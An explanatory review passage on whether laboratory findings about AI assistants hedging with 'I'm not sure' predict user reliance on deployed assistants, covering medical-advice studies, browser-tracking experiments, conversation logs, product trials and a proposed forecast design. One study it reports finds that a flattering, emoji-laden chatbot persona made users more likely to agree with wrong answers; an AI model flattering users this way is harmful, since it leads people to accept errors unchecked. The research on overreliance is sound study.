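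The claim "The more detailed the uncertainty information, the more people rely on AI" is too strong. Only one of the two detailed displays raised agreement, the displays differed in method and format as well as detail, and nobody has tested them on more than eight questions.

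## Testing whether results hold for deployed assistants

A company deciding whether its assistant should write "I'm not sure" learns little from a claim about graduates on Prolific who answered eight medical questions. Its users differ from those participants in ways that probably matter:

| In most experiments | In everyday use | What this could do to a hedge's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose the questions | People ask about their own work, health and plans | Weaken it, because people know more to weigh against the hedge |
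| The AI's answer appears automatically | People decide whether to ask | Extend it, because a hedge may put people off asking next time |
| The reply is fixed | People can ask what the doubt is about | Change it in either direction |
| The system is new to participants | People may have used it for months | Weaken it, if they have learned that hedged answers are usually right |
| A wrong answer costs a few cents at most | A wrong answer can cost money or health | Strengthen it, because checking is worth more |
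| The AI is often wrong on half the questions | The AI is usually right | Make it less useful, because more of the hedged answers are right |

These influences pull in different directions, so nobody can work out the total by reasoning.

The falling error rate also makes experiments harder to build. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) looked for questions that search-enabled models had answered badly on Search Arena, a public platform where people compare two models' answers. Newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers kept one and wrote five others on subjects where sources conflict. For example, many sources name Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, although dolphins did so earlier. If the remaining errors are mostly of this kind, a hedge that sends people to a search engine may help less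 than it did with the mistakes models made in 2023, because the search turns up the same wrong answer.

Researchers also need to know how often an assistant hedges. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 counts are a poor guide to ordinary conversations now. A brief search found no hedging rate for a current model, but conversation logs could supply one. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched two large collections of chats for "uncertainty cues" using a fixed list of text patterns. Any rate from such a list depends on the patterns, which here cover statements about the limits of an answer as well as hedges. The chats also mix many models from 2023 to 2025. A company would do better to count hedges in a random sample of its own assistant's replies and check how many of the hedged answers are right.

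### Direction, size and ranking

A laboratory experiment may correctly predict whether hedges lower reliance on a deployed assistant but be wrong about how much they lower it and which wording lowers it most.

*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) compared laboratory and field results for 217 psychological effects from 82 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. The results matched best in industrial and organisational psychology, while effects from social psychology laboratories changed sign most often. Large laboratory effects held up better than small or medium ones. The six-point drop in agreement in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues is small by this standard, at about 0.15 standard deviations, and reacting to "I'm not sure" seems closer to social psychology than to personnel selection. Both points give some reason to doubt that the drop would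 hold for deployed assistants.

The evidence is strongest for the direction of the effect. Verbal hedges lowered agreement in the medical experiment and reliance in the capital-city game, two very different tasks. This pattern may not hold for every way of showing uncertainty, since red shading on doubtful words may have raised agreement in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

The **size** of the effect in deployed assistants is much less certain. Hedges had a far larger effect in the game than in the medical experiment, so there is no single laboratory effect to apply to products. Hedges in a product also appear where the model puts them, which may not be where the errors are. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which tested models on instructions for placing pieces, reports that they expressed uncertainty in proportion to a signal too weak to trigger a hedge cleanly.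 People have less reason to heed such hedges than ones that researchers have matched to the errors.

Laboratory rankings of how much reliance different wordings attract are reasonably safe to apply to deployed assistants only when the wordings express very different levels of confidence. "I'm certain" will probably attract more reliance than "I'm not sure, maybe" almost anywhere. But neither the medical experiment nor the game could reliably separate the effects of similar wordings, so a company can't yet use laboratory results to choose between two polite ways of admitting doubt.

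### Methods that come closer to use

| Method | What it can measure | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Live assistant in an experiment, with logging | What people ask, their follow-up questions, and their final answers against the truth | Questions they would have asked unprompted |
| Browser extension | Which sites and other assistants people open | What they read there, and people who refuse to install it |
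| Diary | People's own questions, their reasons, and consequences days later | Uses they forget or don't notice |
| Conversation logs | Hedging rates and users' replies on a large scale | Whether answers were right, and checks made elsewhere |
| Randomized test inside a product | The effect of a hedge on real users | Whether those users ended up better informed |

Nobody seems to have used a diary to study hedges, but the method would be simple. Participants would note each day what they asked, whether the assistant sounded unsure, what they did, and later whether the answer was right. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes days or weeks later when people ask for advice or help with planning, and few other methods can do this. However, people will forget quick questions and hedges they skimmed past, so diaries will overrepresent memorable hedges. Asking participants to attach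 the conversation to each entry would show how many hedges they missed.

### Real people and a model's own score

Many studies of hedges assume that a person would actually receive the prepared answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tests that assumption, though it didn't study hedges. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific and gave each up to two of ten invented medical cases. Participants decided what care to seek, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

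The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave each case directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
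| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right care, which people did about 43% of the time.

Much of the loss shown in the table occurred because people left out information. Models that nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full case did so in only about two-thirds of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other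 to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then did little better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Hedges that marked the less likely conditions might have helped, though nobody tested that. They would have helped the person with the headache less, because the model would have had to ask about the missing symptom.

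Some of the gap between models and people comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it matched at least one condition on the doctors' list, which favours anyone who lists many conditions. The scoring can't explain why participants with an assigned model did worse than those without one.

Bean and colleagues also tried two ways to predict people's performance without human participants. The first used 236 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, matched to the conditions in the cases. Models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, and in several cases they scored above 80% on the matching questions while their users scored below 20%. The second replaced participants with copies of GPT-4o told to act as patients. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either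 all the simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

The simulated patients also poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. When their score for choosing the right care was ten points higher on one case than on another, the human score was only two to three points higher on average. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to human scores. Language models standing in for people in the Rel-A.I. experiment had similar trouble reproducing differences between subjects.

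This is strong evidence that scores obtained without real users can mislead, at least for models from 2024. But it comes from a laboratory study in which participants were given invented symptoms and paid a flat £2.25, and the researchers acknowledge that participants felt none of the urgency of real illness. Someone with a real headache would probably describe it more fully than someone working from a written case. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will do better.

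### When people can check anywhere

Yazan and colleagues gave participants more freedom to check answers. They kept 199 of the 231 people who took part through Prolific, each of whom answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed a prepared answer to each question, and could then discuss it and search the web. Three of the prepared answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could also use any website or other AI tool. A button opened a web search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus 10p per right answer.

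The study varied the chatbot's warmth rather than its hedging. One randomly chosen group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

People varied widely in how often they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for some questions but not others. In the statistical models, nearly all the unexplained variation in checking came from differences between people, and almost none came from differences between questions. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked.

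People weren't directing their checks at the chatbot's errors, so a hedge that marked likely errors would give them information they lacked. But people who check everything can't check more, and people who never check may ignore hedges. If only the 54 people in between react to hedges, a 20-point effect on them would appear as about five points in the whole sample. Another sample with more habitual checkers would then show a smaller effect from the same hedge. Researchers could test this by recording how often people check plain answers in a first block of questions, then randomly adding hedges in a second.

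In the extension's data, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, so a study that logged only clicks on the chatbot's sources would have missed almost all of their checking. The search button probably drew people away from the links.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (*p* = .030). The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also nearly twice as high, but that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = .057), and the effect for all answers together wasn't significant either (*p* = .077). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth makes people agree with wrong answers, but the two effects are almost the same size, so the data don't show that warmth affects agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. Warmth may well make people agree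 more in general, in which case "I'm not sure" could have less effect in a cheerful reply than in a dry one, and a laboratory study that uses a neutral chatbot would miss this.

They also advise people to consult other AI tools, because participants who did so were more accurate. But these participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual. They may simply have been better at this kind of question.

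Most people who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical. Some may have used another browser window to avoid tracking. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, so some of the most reliant people are missing. One of the six questions has a debatable answer. The researchers say that France was the first country to recognise internet access as a basic human right, in 2009, and treat Estonia's law of 2000 as the wrong answer, though they admit that the choice depends on the wording.

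### What conversation logs show

Conversation logs contain questions that people chose to ask. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from publicly shared conversations and from a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. A language model sorted the users' messages into checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer) and accepting (carrying on without doing either). Of the 368,644 messages that responded to a claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

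Users generally checked and challenged answers more often when the answers contained uncertainty cues, which fits the direction found in the laboratory. Of the 11 features studied, only uncertainty was associated more with checking than with challenging, though the difference was small. Users seem to have taken hedges slightly more as a reason to ask further questions than as a reason to object. The difference also appeared in conversations about technical help, where asking a further question is often the quickest way to solve the problem.

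But the assistant decided when to hedge, and it may have done so on hard or badly worded questions that would have led people to ask more anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation. They couldn't adjust for how hard each question was, and they describe their results as associations.

Acceptance, which researchers most want to know about, is also hard to measure from logs. Someone who reads a hedge, looks the answer up in another tab and returns satisfied appears to have accepted it without checking, and someone who reads a hedge and closes the chat is missing from the data because the analysis needs a next message. Biswas and Lin had one person review 200 messages that the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging. The reviewer agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels, respectively, but nobody reviewed the other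 messages to see how many cases the model had missed.

Conversation logs from deployed assistants don't record whether the answers were right, so researchers can't use them alone to tell overreliance from sensible acceptance. Experts could grade a random sample of answers, but only where the question has a definite answer and the conversation contains enough context. Many conversations don't meet these conditions, because people often ask for advice or help with writing.

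Incident reports have the opposite weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues used language models to search 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on an AI without adequate checks. Such cases made up a sustained share of the reports from 2015 to 2025. This is evidence that overreliance causes harm outside the laboratory, but it can't establish how often, because nobody files a report when an unchecked answer turns out to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm is limited and attribute this partly, perhaps rightly, to the lack of good measures.

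### Randomized tests inside a product

Companies can randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and compare how the users behave. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes one such test of a redesigned assistant, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one. Under the new version, the share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the share of cases that went to a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. Because a large change in what an assistant writes can come with little change in what happens to users, a test of hedges should measure what happens to users. The share of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12, so even 2,674 users were too few to show whether the new version increased that share.

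The most useful feature of *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of a sales chatbot, is a comparison that changed only the underlying model and kept the interface, tools, prompt and safety rules the same. Engaged conversion, a measure of sales, was 21.6% higher with the specially trained model. The trial also tracked returns, cancellations and complaints to catch harm that would not show up in sales figures. A test of hedges could likewise change only the hedge and follow up for signs that people had acted on a wrong answer. Sales alone would be a poor outcome measure, because a hedge that stopped someone from buying the wrong product would count as a failure.

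A few searches found no published field test, by a company or by academics, of uncertainty expressions in a deployed assistant. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The tests that Microsoft recommends to product teams don't help outsiders judge whether laboratory results hold unless the findings are published.

### Forecasting the result of a trial

Researchers could settle much of this by using laboratory data to predict a hedge's effect and publishing the prediction before they run the trial in a product. If they ran the trial first, they could explain almost any result as consistent with the laboratory data.

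1. Draw a random sample of questions that people have asked the assistant, have experts grade its answers, and record which ones it hedged.
2. Prepare three versions of each hedged reply, with no hedge, with "I'm not sure, but" and with "It's not clear, but". Test them in an experiment where participants can check any source, and log behaviour that the product can also log, such as opening a link or asking a follow-up question.
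3. Reweight the results to match the shares of right and wrong answers in real use, then register a forecast with a range.
4. Randomly assign the assistant's users to the same three versions for several weeks.
5. Compare the results with the forecast.

The forecast should specify what would count as a failure. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Prediction | Forecast | It fails if the trial shows that |
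|---|---|---|
| Direction | Both hedges increase checking | Either hedge leaves checking unchanged, within a narrow margin, or reduces it |
| Size | "I'm not sure" increases checking by 6 to 14 points | The increase is clearly outside that range |
| Ranking | "I'm not sure" increases checking more than "It's not clear" | The order is clearly the reverse |

The trial should compare only replies that the assistant would have hedged. If it hedges one reply in ten, and a hedge raises the share of replies that users check from 25% to 31%, the rise averaged over all replies is only 0.6 points. Detecting a six-point rise with 80% power takes about 870 users per group, counting one reply each, and detecting a 0.6-point rise takes about 82,000. In every group, including the one that sees no hedges, the software therefore has to mark the replies that the assistant would have hedged. The main comparison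 should use each user's first marked reply, because a hedge may change what people ask next. Later replies can show whether the effect fades as users get used to hedges.

Users who check an answer don't necessarily make a better decision. To measure decisions more directly, researchers could ask a random sample of users a day later whether they had used the answer, and have experts grade those answers without knowing which version the user saw. Many users won't reply, so this would be a weaker second measure.

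A single trial gives only a few numbers, which could match the forecast by luck. A better test would cover perhaps 30 combinations of wording and subject and plot the field effect of each against its laboratory effect. If the points lie close to a line with a slope of one, laboratory effect sizes carry over to the field. If the slope is 0.3, laboratory experiments exaggerate the effects but still rank the wordings correctly. If there is no relationship, companies shouldn't use laboratory results to choose between wordings. Random error in the laboratory estimates flattens the slope, so each estimate would need many participants and questions.

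Removing hedges from answers about drug doses or chest pain could injure someone, so an ethical trial would compare only different hedges on those questions and test unhedged answers on safer topics. Researchers would then still lack a field estimate of how hedged answers compare with unhedged ones on medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' experiment.
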